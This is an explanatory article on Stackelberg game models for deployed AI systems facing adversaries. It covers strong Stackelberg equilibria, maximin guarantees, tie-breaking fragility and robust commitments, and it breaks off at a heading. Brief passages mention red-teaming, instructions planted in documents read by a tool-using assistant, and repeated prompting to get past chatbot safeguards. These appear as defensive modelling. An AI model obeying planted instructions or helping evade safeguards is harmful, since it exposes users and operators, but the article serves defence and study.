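# Stackelberg Models for AI Systems Facing Human Adversaries: Worst-Case Guarantees Without a Detailed Human Model

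## What is a Stackelberg game, and why would an AI system commit first?

A Stackelberg game models a situation in which one party, the leader, commits to a course of action, and another, the follower, sees the commitment and responds to it. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 to study competition in markets, where a firm can gain an advantage by setting its output before its rivals do. Its best-known modern uses are in security, where a police force decides how to patrol, as at Los Angeles airport from 2007, and an attacker watches the patrols before picking a target. Many AI systems are in a similar position. After a company releases a spam filter, a fraud detector or a chatbot, the system's behaviour stays fixed for a while, and some people look for inputs that defeat it.

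The designers of an AI system usually know little about its human adversaries. They may not know what an attacker wants, how carefully the attacker reasons, or how much of the system's behaviour the attacker has seen. Instead of predicting the attacker's response, they can choose the commitment that does best against the worst response they consider possible. A very small game is enough to introduce the definitions needed to work out how much protection this gives, and how much the system loses by it when the person turns out to be careless or friendly.

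### A two-by-two game

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, use the game below to show the advantage of leading. The leader chooses row a or row b, and the follower chooses column c or column d. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. Row a gives the leader one more than row b in either column, so the leader plays a. The follower can work this out and plays c, which gives the follower 1 against a, while d gives 0. The leader gets 2. The pair (a, c) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

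If the leader announces b and sticks to it, the follower's best response is d, and the leader gets 3. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff against the commitment. Row b is still worse for the leader in both columns, but the leader gains because the commitment leads the follower to choose the other column.

The leader can do even better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. The follower may know the probabilities but doesn't know which action will be drawn. If the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, the follower expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so it chooses d. The leader then gets 4 half the time and 3 the other half, or 3.5 on average.

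Pita and colleagues end their example with the even mix, but the leader can do better. If the leader plays a with probability p, the follower expects p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, so d remains a best response as long as p is no more than 2/3. While the follower plays d, the leader earns 3 + p, which reaches its maximum of 3.67 at p = 2/3. Above that point, the follower switches to c and the leader's payoff falls to 1 + p.

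| Leader's commitment | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a for certain | c | 2 |
| b for certain | d | 3 |
| a and b equally often | d | 3.5 |
| a with probability 2/3 | c or d (a tie) | 3.67 if the follower plays d |

The last row is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the leader's best commitment if the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The tie-breaking rule is partly technical, because without it the leader could always do better by moving p a little closer to 2/3, and no single commitment would be the best. The usual defence of the rule is that the leader can make the follower strictly prefer the action the leader wants while giving up very little. At p = 0.66, the follower expects 0.68 from d and 0.66 from c, so d is strictly better, and the leader still gets 3.66. However, a real person might not notice a difference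 of 0.02, and the next section discusses how the SSE fails around such ties.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a nearly identical game and concludes that a leader who cannot randomise captures none of the gain from commitment. That is too strong for either game, because committing to always play b already raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3. In the game here, randomising adds the remaining 0.67.

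The other important commitment is the maximin strategy, which maximizes the leader's expected payoff against whichever follower action is worst for the leader. In this game, c is worse for the leader at every p, giving 1 + p compared with 3 + p for d. The leader therefore plays a for certain and guarantees itself 2, whatever the follower wants or does. This is 1.67 less than the 3.67 the leader would get from the SSE commitment if the follower played a best response.

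### Opposed, mixed and shared interests

The follower's payoffs determine how much the leader can gain above that floor. If the leader's four payoffs stay the same and the follower's are their exact negatives, the game is zero-sum. The follower then always prefers c, because c always gives the leader less than d, and the leader's best commitment is a, worth 2. If the follower instead receives exactly what the leader receives, the game is a common-payoff game. The leader then plays a, the follower plays d, and each gets 4. The original table lies between these cases and is a general-sum game, because the players' interests conflict in some cells and coincide in others.

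Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the maximin strategy and Nash equilibrium all give the leader the same value. So a leader who plays maximin in a general-sum game acts as though the follower's only aim were to harm the leader. That is true of some attackers, but often it isn't, since a thief wants the money and has no particular interest in how much the owner suffers.

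Korzhyk and colleagues also explain why leading never hurts a player who can randomise. The leader can always commit to its own Nash equilibrium strategy. The follower then plays a best response, breaking ties in the leader's favour, so the leader does at least as well as in the equilibrium. Leading can hurt a player who cannot randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must announce a single gesture in advance loses every round to an opponent who wants to win, while one who announces an even mix of the three breaks even on average.

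### Finding the best commitment

Graphing the leader's payoff against p works for two rows but is impractical for fifty. In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began the systematic study of how to compute optimal commitments. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) sets out the standard method. The follower's expected payoff from mixing actions is an average of the payoffs from each action, so mixing can never beat the best single action. The leader can therefore assume that the follower will play a single action, and can try each possibility in turn.

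Write L(i, j) and F(i, j) for the payoffs of leader and follower when the leader plays i and the follower plays j, and xᵢ for the probability that the leader puts on action i. For each follower action j, the leader solves this problem:

maximise Σᵢ xᵢ L(i, j)

subject to Σᵢ xᵢ F(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ F(i, k) for every other follower action k,

with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The inequality in the second line makes j a best response. The objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even at large sizes. If no commitment can make j a best response, the program for j has no solution and the leader discards it. The leader then uses the commitment from the remaining program with the highest value.

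The small game needs two programs, one for each column. For column c, the leader maximises 1 + p subject to p ≥ 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3, which gives p = 1 and a value of 2. For column d, the leader maximises 3 + p subject to p ≤ 2/3, which gives p = 2/3 and a value of 3.67. The second solution is the SSE because its value is higher. It leaves the follower tied between c and d because the leader raises p as far as the constraint allows.

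Conitzer and Korzhyk showed that one can merge all these programs into a single larger program. The merged program ran considerably faster on most types of randomly generated games with fifty actions per player, though their early trials suggested that the advantage shrinks in larger games.

Maximin needs only one program: choose the probabilities xᵢ and a number γ to maximize γ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢ L(i, j) ≥ γ for every follower action j. The program doesn't use the follower's payoffs F, so a designer can solve it without knowing what the follower wants.

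### Security games

Much of the evidence about how people respond to commitments comes from one special class. In a security game the leader is a defender with too few guards for the targets that need them, and the follower is an attacker who chooses one target. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, describe the defender's mixed strategy by the probability xᵢ that a guard covers target i. If the attacker strikes a covered target, the defender receives a reward Rᵈ(i) and the attacker a penalty Pᵃ(i). At an uncovered target the attacker receives a reward Rᵃ(i) and the defender a penalty Pᵈ(i). The expected payoffs from an attack on target i are then

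attacker: Uᵃ(i) = xᵢ Pᵃ(i) + (1 − xᵢ) Rᵃ(i)

defender: Uᵈ(i) = xᵢ Rᵈ(i) + (1 − xᵢ) Pᵈ(i)

Each player's reward exceeds that player's penalty at every target, so extra coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game is still not necessarily zero-sum, because the two sides can value the targets differently.

Yang and colleagues turned this into an online game with eight gates and three guards. In one round, a guard stood behind gate 1 with probability 0.59. A player who opened it gained 8 points if it was unguarded and lost 3 if it was guarded. The expected score was 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8, or about 1.5 points, so attacking the gate was worthwhile on average even though it was probably guarded. There are 56 ways to place three guards at eight gates. When any guard can go to any gate, the defender can work with eight probabilities that add up to three instead of the 56 placements,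 which keeps the computation small.

Minimising harm to oneself and minimising gain to the attacker are different aims in these games. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets that the attacker values equally but the defender does not. Covering each target a third of the time minimises the attacker's best payoff. The maximin strategy, which minimises the defender's worst-case loss, instead covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

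### A follower who makes mistakes

All of this supposes that the follower finds the best response. People often miss it, and they miss it more often when the alternatives are nearly as good. The commonest way to represent this is quantal response, an idea that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory. It is a behavioural model, meaning a fitted description of how likely people are to choose each action. In its logit form, the probability that the attacker chooses target i is

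qᵢ = exp(λ Uᵃ(i)) / Σₖ exp(λ Uᵃ(k))

where the sum runs over all targets and λ, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random. As λ grows without limit it becomes the best response. In between, better actions are likelier but never certain, and the odds between any two actions depend only on the difference in their expected payoffs.

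If the leader plays the even mix in the two-by-two game, the follower gets 0.5 more from d than from c. The leader gets 3.5 if the follower picks d but only 1.5 if the follower picks c.

| λ | Probability that the follower plays d | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 3.35 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.49 |

λ can only be interpreted relative to the units of payoff. Doubling every payoff in the follower's table has the same effect as doubling λ, so an estimate from one game does not automatically carry over to another.

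Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, proved that the value of the best commitment against a logit follower approaches the SSE value as λ grows, under a condition that most games satisfy. The value need not rise steadily, however. In their games, in which a defender plants decoys on a computer network, a nearly random attacker did little damage. The defender's value was lowest against a moderately random attacker, with λ near 0.5, and then climbed back towards the SSE value as λ grew. A perfectly rational follower is therefore not always the worst case, and a follower's mistakes can hurt the leader.

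### The AI system as leader

A deployed AI system mostly has no choice but to move first. Its developers set its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input, when they fix the model's weights, its instructions and the filters around it, and everyone else acts afterwards. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2025) lists AI red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults, among the applications of these games, since the provider deploys a model and users then find adversarial uses for it.

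The follower doesn't have to be a criminal, or even the system's user. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, treats the organisation making the predictions as the leader, its model's weights as the leader's action, and the people affected as the followers. The organisation wants its model to turn down the cases that deserve it, but some of those people would rather be let through. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe an assistant that reads documents for its user and can use tools. If an outsider has planted instructions in one of those documents, the user is innocent and the follower is whoever wrote the instructions.

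Calling an AI system the "leader" is meaningful only if the follower can observe its commitment and the commitment lasts. Attackers rarely see a model's weights, but they can observe its behavior easily and thoroughly by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment, but notes that a leader is not committed if someone can retrain it.

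Developers retrain and patch their systems, some of them constantly, but this weakens the analogy less than it seems to, because a policy only has to stay fixed for as long as an attacker needs to study it and act. An attack that takes an afternoon to find can succeed against a system that changes every month. Developers can also commit to something that lasts longer than a set of model weights. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender first commits to a plan for how much to spend on finding vulnerabilities and on repairing them after an attack, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The spending plan stays fixed even as the defences change from round to round.

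The formulas above count one draw from the leader's mixed strategy for each choice by the follower, but a person who can resubmit the same prompt gets a fresh draw every time. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, at least one of a hundred tries will succeed with probability 0.63. A model of such a system has to treat the whole series of attempts as a single follower action, or it will badly overstate the defender's expected payoff.

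### Three things a designer may lack

To compute an SSE, the leader must know the follower's payoffs. But a follower who has seen the commitment can respond well without knowing the leader's payoffs, as Korzhyk and colleagues point out. Pita and colleagues distinguish three things the leader's designer may be uncertain about: the adversary's rewards, rationality, and observations.

With the even mix, the designer expects the follower to choose d, for a payoff of 3.5. The follower might choose c instead for several reasons. First, the designer may be wrong about the follower's goals. If the outcome (b, d) is worth 0.5 to the follower rather than 2, d yields 0.25 on average and c yields 0.5, so a perfectly rational follower plays c. Second, the table may have the goals right, but the follower may reason imperfectly. At λ = 1, the follower picks c 38 per cent of the time. Third, the follower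 may reason faultlessly from a poor sample. In ten draws from the even mix, a comes up seven or more times about 17 per cent of the time. A follower who sees this and takes the frequency at face value will conclude that the leader plays a more than two-thirds of the time, and will choose c.

In each case, the leader gets 1.5 whenever the follower plays c, so a designer who sees only that choice cannot tell which of the three explanations is right. The explanations call for different repairs. Better payoff estimates won't fix the problem if the follower misjudged the odds, and publishing the odds won't fix it if the follower wants something else.

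Korzhyk and colleagues found one large class of security games in which an SSE strategy is a sound choice for the defender whether or not a rational attacker has observed it. In these games, a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, which makes every SSE strategy for the defender a Nash equilibrium strategy too. The result assumes that the attacker strikes a single target, and it can fail when the attacker can strike several at once.

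Maximin requires none of the three kinds of knowledge, but it does require a complete list of the follower's possible actions. In Yang and colleagues' game, that list is the eight gates. Nobody has written such a list for a chatbot. It would have to cover every wording, every preceding conversation and every document or tool the system can reach.

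## What does the guarantee promise, and when does it fail?

In the small game, the maximin strategy, row a, earns at least 2 on average against every follower, while the SSE commitment earns 3.67 only against a follower who plays a best response and breaks the tie in the leader's favour. SSE values are therefore less safe than maximin values, though people often quote them as if they were equally safe.

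The maximin promise also covers followers who randomise. Suppose the follower picks each action j with probability qⱼ. The leader's expected payoff is then

Σⱼ qⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢ L(i, j)) ≥ Σⱼ qⱼ γ = γ

because the maximin program makes every sum in brackets at least γ. The follower's motives don't appear anywhere in this line, so it holds for a malicious follower, a confused one, or one who chooses by rolling dice. It does require the follower to choose before learning which row the leader has drawn.

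### Expected values and single outcomes

Both promises are about averages over the leader's randomisation. In the three-target example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching an attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing if the guard is elsewhere. Covering the targets with the maximin probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 gives the defender an expected payoff of 6/11, or about 0.55, whichever target is attacked. But in a single attack on the third target, the defender gets 3 with probability 2/11 and nothing the other 82 per cent of the time.

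Repetition makes the defender's average payoff more predictable if it makes a new random draw each time. Over a hundred attacks on the third target, the defender's total averages about 55 and will usually fall between 30 and 80. A bank that faces thousands of small frauds can therefore treat the guarantee as a fair forecast of its lowest average payoff per case. An organisation worried about one catastrophic attack can't, because maximin protects it against the worst follower action but not against bad luck in its own draw. It could give catastrophes a much larger negative payoff, but the guarantee would still be an average of the new payoffs. Only a commitment without randomisation, like row a in the small game, guarantees a minimum payoff in every case.

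A commitment's average payoff against real people depends on what fraction of them choose each action when they face that commitment. The mathematics doesn't give these fractions, and only experiments can show them. In the small game, people who choose d against row a give the leader 4, which is more than the SSE value, while people who choose c against the SSE commitment give the leader 1.67, which is less than the maximin value.

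### Why mistakes are harmless in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, the designer does not need to account for human error. The leader's maximin strategy, usually called the minimax strategy in this setting, guarantees an expected payoff of at least some value v. A follower who plays a best response minimizes the leader's expected payoff, which is then exactly v. Any other action or mixture of actions gives the leader at least v, so a follower who departs from the best response for any reason cannot make the leader worse off.

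In the zero-sum version of the small game, a follower who mistakenly plays d against row a gives the leader 4 instead of 2. The follower's payoff falls from −2 to −4, so the leader gains exactly what the follower loses.

The leader has a guaranteed minimum payoff in every game. In zero-sum games, unlike games in general, this minimum equals the most the leader could expect against a perfect opponent, so a leader who plans for the worst gives up nothing if the worst happens. The guarantee also holds if the follower misread the odds, got bored, or wanted something the designer never thought of.

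The human's mistakes don't hurt the leader here, but the leader may not profit from them as much as it could. In rock-paper-scissors, an even mix only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a leader who noticed the habit could win every round. But a leader who changes strategy to exploit the habit loses the worst-case guarantee. If the human is a partner rather than an adversary, their mistakes hurt the leader too.

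### What goes wrong in a general-sum game

With the original payoffs, the follower is tied between c and d at the SSE commitment. If it chooses c, the leader gets 1.67, which is less than the 2 it could have had by ignoring the follower's payoffs. This doesn't require a mistake by the follower, because c is also a best response.

The zero-sum proof fails because the follower no longer ranks the columns in the opposite order to the leader. A follower can now reduce the leader's payoff by two points while giving up little or none of its own.

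The leader's payoff is one point higher in row a than in row b in either column, so putting probability 1/3 on b lowers the expected payoff by a third of a point for any given choice by the follower. In return, the leader hopes to move the follower from c to d, which is worth two points. Let s be the probability that the follower chooses d against the SSE commitment, and t the probability that the follower chooses d against row a, the maximin strategy. The SSE commitment earns 1.67 + 2s and the maximin strategy earns 2 + 2t, so the SSE commitment is better only if s exceeds t by more than one-sixth. For a rational follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour, t = 0 and s = 1, so the leader earns 3.67 with the SSE commitment and 2 with maximin. If the follower tosses a coin whatever the leader does, the leader earns 2.67 with the SSE commitment and 3 with maximin.

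The attacker's choice between equally attractive targets can matter much more. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a defender with one guard, who must cover targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker never wants to attack target 3 or 4. In the SSE, the guard spends half the time on each pair, so the attacker expects 3.5 from either target 1 or target 2. The defender gets 9.5 if the attacker picks target 1 and −2.5 if it picks target 2. Guarding the first pair all the time would have guaranteed the defender −2.

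### Can the leader count on favourable ties?

Some writers defend the tie-breaking rule because an indifferent follower loses nothing by doing the leader a favour. This seems a weak reason when the follower is an adversary such as a burglar, though Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) accept it for a single follower in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*.

The game theorists Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir offer a better defence. Different ways of breaking ties can give the leader different equilibrium payoffs. Their 2004 paper, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, shows that the set of possible payoffs is an interval, and that it shrinks to a single number in generic games, roughly those whose payoffs contain no exact coincidences. Their published article, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), also covers non-generic games.

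The small game shows why the result holds. Even if the follower always breaks ties against the leader, the leader can commit to p = 0.66, just below the tie at p = 2/3, and earn 3.66. Committing to p = 0.666 earns 3.666, and so on, so the leader can get as close to 3.67 as it likes. The pessimistic and optimistic values are therefore equal, although no single commitment attains the pessimistic one.

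This doesn't work in every game. If a patrol boat always covers two neighbouring piers at once, and an attacker values the piers equally, the defender can't break the tie by adjusting the boat's schedule. If one pier holds a ferry and the other is empty, the SSE value is calculated as if the attacker will choose the empty one. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) describes ties as a recurring situation in security games and notes that researchers had applied the small-adjustment argument to games with scheduling constraints without studying systematically whether it held. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) still adopts the favourable rule as the standard convention in the field.

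The rule has further problems when there are more players. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) considers two defenders who each protect one target. An indifferent attacker can't favour both, because attacking one spares the other. Companies whose chatbots are equally easy to misuse would be in the same position. Li and colleagues point out that with several followers, the leader's favourite equilibrium may be one that all the followers would like to leave, and the result can be disastrous for a leader who counts on it.

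### Almost every mixed commitment sits on a tie

Even where von Stengel and Zamir's defence works, it protects the value but not the commitment that is supposed to deliver it. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call an SSE unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader strictly less. They proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the game has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

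In outline, the proof starts with the set of commitments to which each follower action is a best response. In the small game, column d is a best response when p is at most 2/3, and column c is a best response when p is at least 2/3. Within each set the leader's payoff is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners in the small game are 0, 2/3 and 1. A corner at 0 or 1 is a pure commitment. At any other corner two of the sets meet, so the follower has at least two best responses. The leader would be indifferent between those responses only by a numerical coincidence, which has probability zero.

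Von Stengel and Zamir show that good commitments exist near the tie, and Bulinski and colleagues show that the best one is at the tie, so the two results are compatible. At p = 0.66 the leader no longer needs the follower to break a tie in its favour, but it still needs a follower who will not give up 0.02 of a point. If the follower carelessly accepts that loss, the leader loses two points. Bulinski and colleagues warn about this kind of follower, and the robust commitments described in the next section are deliberately set at a distance from the tie.

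Bulinski and colleagues fixed the follower's payoffs and drew the leader's uniformly between −W and W. The probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and that the leader loses less than Δ from the wrong tie-break is at most proportional to Δ/W. So if mixing is optimal, the loss is rarely negligible compared with the range of payoffs. However, the constant of proportionality depends on the number of actions, and the result doesn't establish how large the loss usually is.

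"Almost all games" also needs some care, because nobody draws real games at random. Zero-sum games make up a vanishingly small share of all possible games, and every SSE in them is stable. But simple security games, where any guard can cover any one target, are if anything worse than random ones. Korzhyk and colleagues give the defender's optimal coverage for these games. Write Rᵃ(i) and Pᵃ(i) for the attacker's reward and penalty at target i, as before, and E for the lowest value to which the defender can hold the attacker's best payoff. Every target with a reward of at least E then gets coverage

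xᵢ = (Rᵃ(i) − E) / (Rᵃ(i) − Pᵃ(i))

and each of them is worth exactly E to the attacker. The defender spreads the guards until all the attractive targets are equally attractive, so the optimum often contains a tie between many targets at once.

### How much value disappears when the tie breaks badly

Rahman and colleagues analyzed how an SSE commitment performs when a slightly noisy attacker faces such a tie. Under logit quantal response, the attacker is equally likely to choose any of the tied targets, however large λ is.

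Let T be the set of tied targets and Dₜ the defender's expected payoff if the attacker picks target t. A defender who uses the SSE convention books the largest Dₜ as the value of the commitment. As λ grows, the attacker stops choosing targets outside T and divides its attacks evenly within it, so the defender's realised value approaches the average of the Dₜ. The commitment is therefore overvalued by

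Δ = max Dₜ − average Dₜ

which is zero only if all the tied targets are worth the same to the defender. In the small game the largest value is 3.67 and the average is 2.67, so the overstatement is a full point. A more rational attacker doesn't reduce it.

The usual remedy, having the leader step back slightly from the tie, isn't enough against a noisy follower. The table gives the leader's expected payoff in the small game against logit followers of different reliability.

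| λ | SSE commitment (p = 2/3) | Small step back (p = 0.66) | Best p for this λ | Payoff at the best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.23 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.76 | 0.53 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 3.42 | 0.65 | 3.64 |

The follower is already quite reliable at λ = 10, but stepping back to 0.66 recovers less than a tenth of a point. Rahman and colleagues show that the leader must create a payoff difference of the order of 1/λ before the follower reliably notices it. Creating that difference can hurt the defender in a security game, because adding protection to the target the defender wants attacked makes it less attractive to the attacker. To steer the attacker there, the defender has to remove protection from that target or add it everywhere else.

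In the larger of their two decoy networks, the gap between booked and realised value depends heavily on which version of the standard severity scores sets the payoffs. The network has sixteen machines with real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and several are duplicates, such as three servers with the Log4Shell flaw. With version 3 scores, the SSE commitment left five targets tied. Its booked value was −76.92 and its realised value was between −77.41 and −77.45, a loss of about half a point. With version 2 scores, it left nine targets tied. Its booked value was −63.1, but most of the tied alternatives were worth between −85.5 and −91.7 to the defender, and the realised value was about −80, a loss of roughly 17 points.

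The researchers compared the SSE commitment with commitments optimised against a logit attacker. They varied the attacker's true λ and the λ that the defender assumed, across two networks and both scoring versions. The logit-based commitment did better in all 144 comparisons, but every attacker was a logit attacker, which favoured it. A second test was more informative because many of its eighteen simulated attackers followed other rules. A single logit-based commitment won against twelve of them, effectively tied with two and lost to four. The losses, of between 0.12 and 0.24 points, were to attackers who concentrate on one best response.

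The paper's headline gains of 46 to 175 per cent come from a separate set of games with rescaled payoffs, so they don't describe the half-point difference above. None of the attackers were people, and both networks use the same eight vulnerabilities. The formula for Δ doesn't depend on these experiments, though, and a designer can calculate Δ for any SSE commitment before using the commitment.

### Wrong payoffs, missing actions and broken promises

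Near a tie, the leader must know the follower's payoffs very precisely. Suppose the outcome (b, d) is worth 1.9 to the follower instead of 2. At p = 2/3 the follower expects 0.63 from d and 0.67 from c, so it chooses c and the leader gets 1.67. An error of 5 per cent in one cell therefore lowers the leader's payoff by two points. If the true figure were 2.1, the leader would lose nothing.

Maximin is much less sensitive to payoff errors, and no tie can turn a small error into a large one. If each of the leader's own payoffs is wrong by at most 0.1, every expected payoff and the guarantee are also wrong by at most 0.1.

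Neither commitment's guarantee holds if the designer leaves out an action the follower can take. If the follower has a third column that the designer omitted, and it gives the leader −10 in both rows, then the guarantee of 2 is false. The zero-sum argument fails in the same way, since it compares the best response only with other actions on the list. Omissions can be subtle. For example, a list of eight gates may look complete but leave out the possibility that two people work together and open two gates.

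The leader must also keep its commitment. Once the follower has chosen d, the leader can get 4 by playing a outright, compared with 3.67 if it keeps mixing. A follower who expects the leader to switch will choose c, leaving the leader with 2. Software that draws from fixed probabilities won't deviate on its own, but its operators might, for example by overriding it when they think they know what the attacker is about to do.

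Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of US air marshals, who fly on selected flights to stop hijackings and have to fly complete round trips. In principle, a marshal could cover only the outward flight and travel home as an ordinary passenger. But then the marshal would have to commit to sitting still during a hijacking on the way back, and the hijackers would have to believe it.

### Does the follower have to see the commitment?

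A leader who plays a Nash equilibrium strategy has no incentive to deviate, because that strategy is already a best response to the follower's equilibrium strategy. This is another reason to value Korzhyk and colleagues' result. They show that every SSE strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy when guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it.

The proof has two steps. The first replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. More coverage still helps the defender at every target, and Korzhyk and colleagues show that the defender has the same Nash strategies in both games. They are the strategies that minimize the attacker's best payoff, and E is that minimum.

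The second step shows that an SSE strategy also holds the attacker to E. Suppose it left the attacker with more than E. The defender could then raise the coverage of all the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them tied and more attractive than any other target. The attacker would still choose from the same targets, but each would be better protected. The original strategy therefore can't have been optimal, so it wasn't an SSE strategy.

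The condition about parts of groups matters in the second step because the defender has to adjust the coverage of each target separately. At Los Angeles airport each checkpoint or dog team covers one place, so the condition holds. It fails for air marshals and in the example with two pairs of targets, where the SSE divides the guard between the pairs but the only Nash strategy keeps the guard at the first pair. Games where the SSE strategy is not a Nash strategy seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack per game, this generally happened in fewer than 6 per cent of games.

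But when attackers could strike two or three targets at once, the SSE strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in many games. In one example, the defender loses 11 points if target 1 is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. An attack on either of the other two targets loses the defender 3 points if the target is unguarded and none if it is guarded. If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard target 1 two-thirds of the time to deter an attack there. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding target 1 has no deterrent effect and saves only one point, so the defender should never do it.

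Even when the result applies, it identifies the defender's strategy but not the payoff the defender will get. Korzhyk and colleagues give a two-target game in which the defender's only Nash strategy is to always guard the first target. The attacker then expects a payoff of 1 from either target. The defender gets 1 if the attacker picks the first target and 0 if it picks the second. The SSE convention assumes the attacker picks the first, so it counts the defender's payoff as 1. This pure commitment is unstable only because two of the attacker's payoffs happen to be equal, a kind of coincidence that Bulinski and colleagues' theorem excludes.

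Most real followers see only part of the commitment. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies games in which the follower can't tell some of the leader's actions apart, as when a user sees that a chatbot refused a request but not which filter stopped it. In the worst case, hiding slightly more from the follower can greatly reduce the leader's utility. In simulated random games, however, the leader got most of the benefit of full observation even when the follower could make only a few distinctions.

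Other followers see only the leader's past actions and have to infer the probabilities from them. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, for settings such as a self-driving car whose stopping habits pedestrians learn over time. A leader can do worse against such a follower than against one who knows the probabilities. For several kinds of follower, they proved that this shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the number of observations. The bound is smaller for leaders who randomise less, and a leader who doesn't randomise at all loses nothing after the first observation.

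Their analysis assumes that the follower has a unique best response, which rules out the SSE commitment in the small game. In about half of all long samples from that commitment, row a appears more than two-thirds of the time, and a follower who trusts the observed frequency will choose c. More observations don't help, and the leader's average payoff stays near 2.67. The even mix is slightly more random but is further from the tie at two-thirds. After a hundred draws from it, fewer than one follower in a thousand would be misled into choosing c, compared with nearly half at p = 0.66.

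## How can a leader guard against any nearly best response?

The SSE commitment assumes that the human follower plays an exact best response, while maximin assumes nothing about what the follower wants or how well it reasons. A leader can take a middle position by assuming that the follower, for whatever reason, gives up less than some amount δ of payoff by not playing a best response. The leader then plans for the response within that range that hurts the leader most.

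Write F(x, j) for the follower's expected payoff from action j against the commitment x, and L(x, j) for the leader's. The near-best responses to x are all the actions j with

F(x, j) > maxₖ F(x, k) − δ

and the leader chooses x so that its lowest L(x, j) over these actions is as high as possible.

In the small game, the follower expects 2(1 − p) from d and p from c, so d is ahead by 2 − 3p. The leader wants c to fall at least δ short, which requires p ≤ (2 − δ)/3. It earns 3 + p from d, so it sets p at that limit and guarantees itself

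3 + (2 − δ)/3 = 11/3 − δ/3.

For δ = 0.5, this gives the even mix and a payoff of 3.5. Against the same range of followers, the SSE commitment guarantees only 1.67 and maximin 2.

The leader's guaranteed payoff falls by a third of a point for each one-point increase in δ, until δ reaches 2. At that point the leader plays b with certainty and gets 3. For any larger δ, no commitment can rule out c, because the follower's payoff from d never exceeds its payoff from c by more than 2. The leader then can't do better than maximin, so its guaranteed payoff drops abruptly from 3 to 2.

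### One margin for three kinds of error

A designer may be wrong about the follower's payoffs, observations or reasoning. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) point out that all three errors look the same in the designer's payoff table, where the follower seems to pick an action slightly worse than the best one. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out which error occurred.

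Suppose every follower payoff in the table is within e of the truth. If the follower picks action j, its true expected payoff is at least as high as that of any other action k. Replacing the true payoffs with the designer's figures lowers j's expected payoff by at most e and raises k's by at most e. On the designer's table, j is therefore at most 2e worse than the best response, so any δ above 2e allows for it. An error of 0.1 in one cell was enough to reduce the leader's payoff from the SSE commitment by two points. A leader who allows for errors of that size in every cell sets δ just above 0.2, plays action a just under 60 per cent of the time, and still gets almost 3.6.

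The argument for poor observation is similar. If the follower assigns at most a share h of the leader's probability to the wrong actions, and its payoffs span a range R, its estimate of each expected payoff is off by at most hR. The action it chooses is then worse than its best response by at most 2hR. Careless reasoning adds a further shortfall s. A leader who faces all three problems at once is safe with any δ above 2e + 2hR + s.

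This sum can make δ much larger than necessary when one of the errors is large. Suppose again that the outcome (b, d) is worth 0.5 to the follower instead of the 2 in the table. Then e is 1.5 and the rule requires a δ above 3, so the leader falls back on maximin. But this follower would still choose d against any p below one-third, which would give the leader up to 3.33. The method suits people who want roughly what the designer thinks they want. A leader who is unsure of their goals does better with an uncertainty set built from payoffs.

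### COBRA

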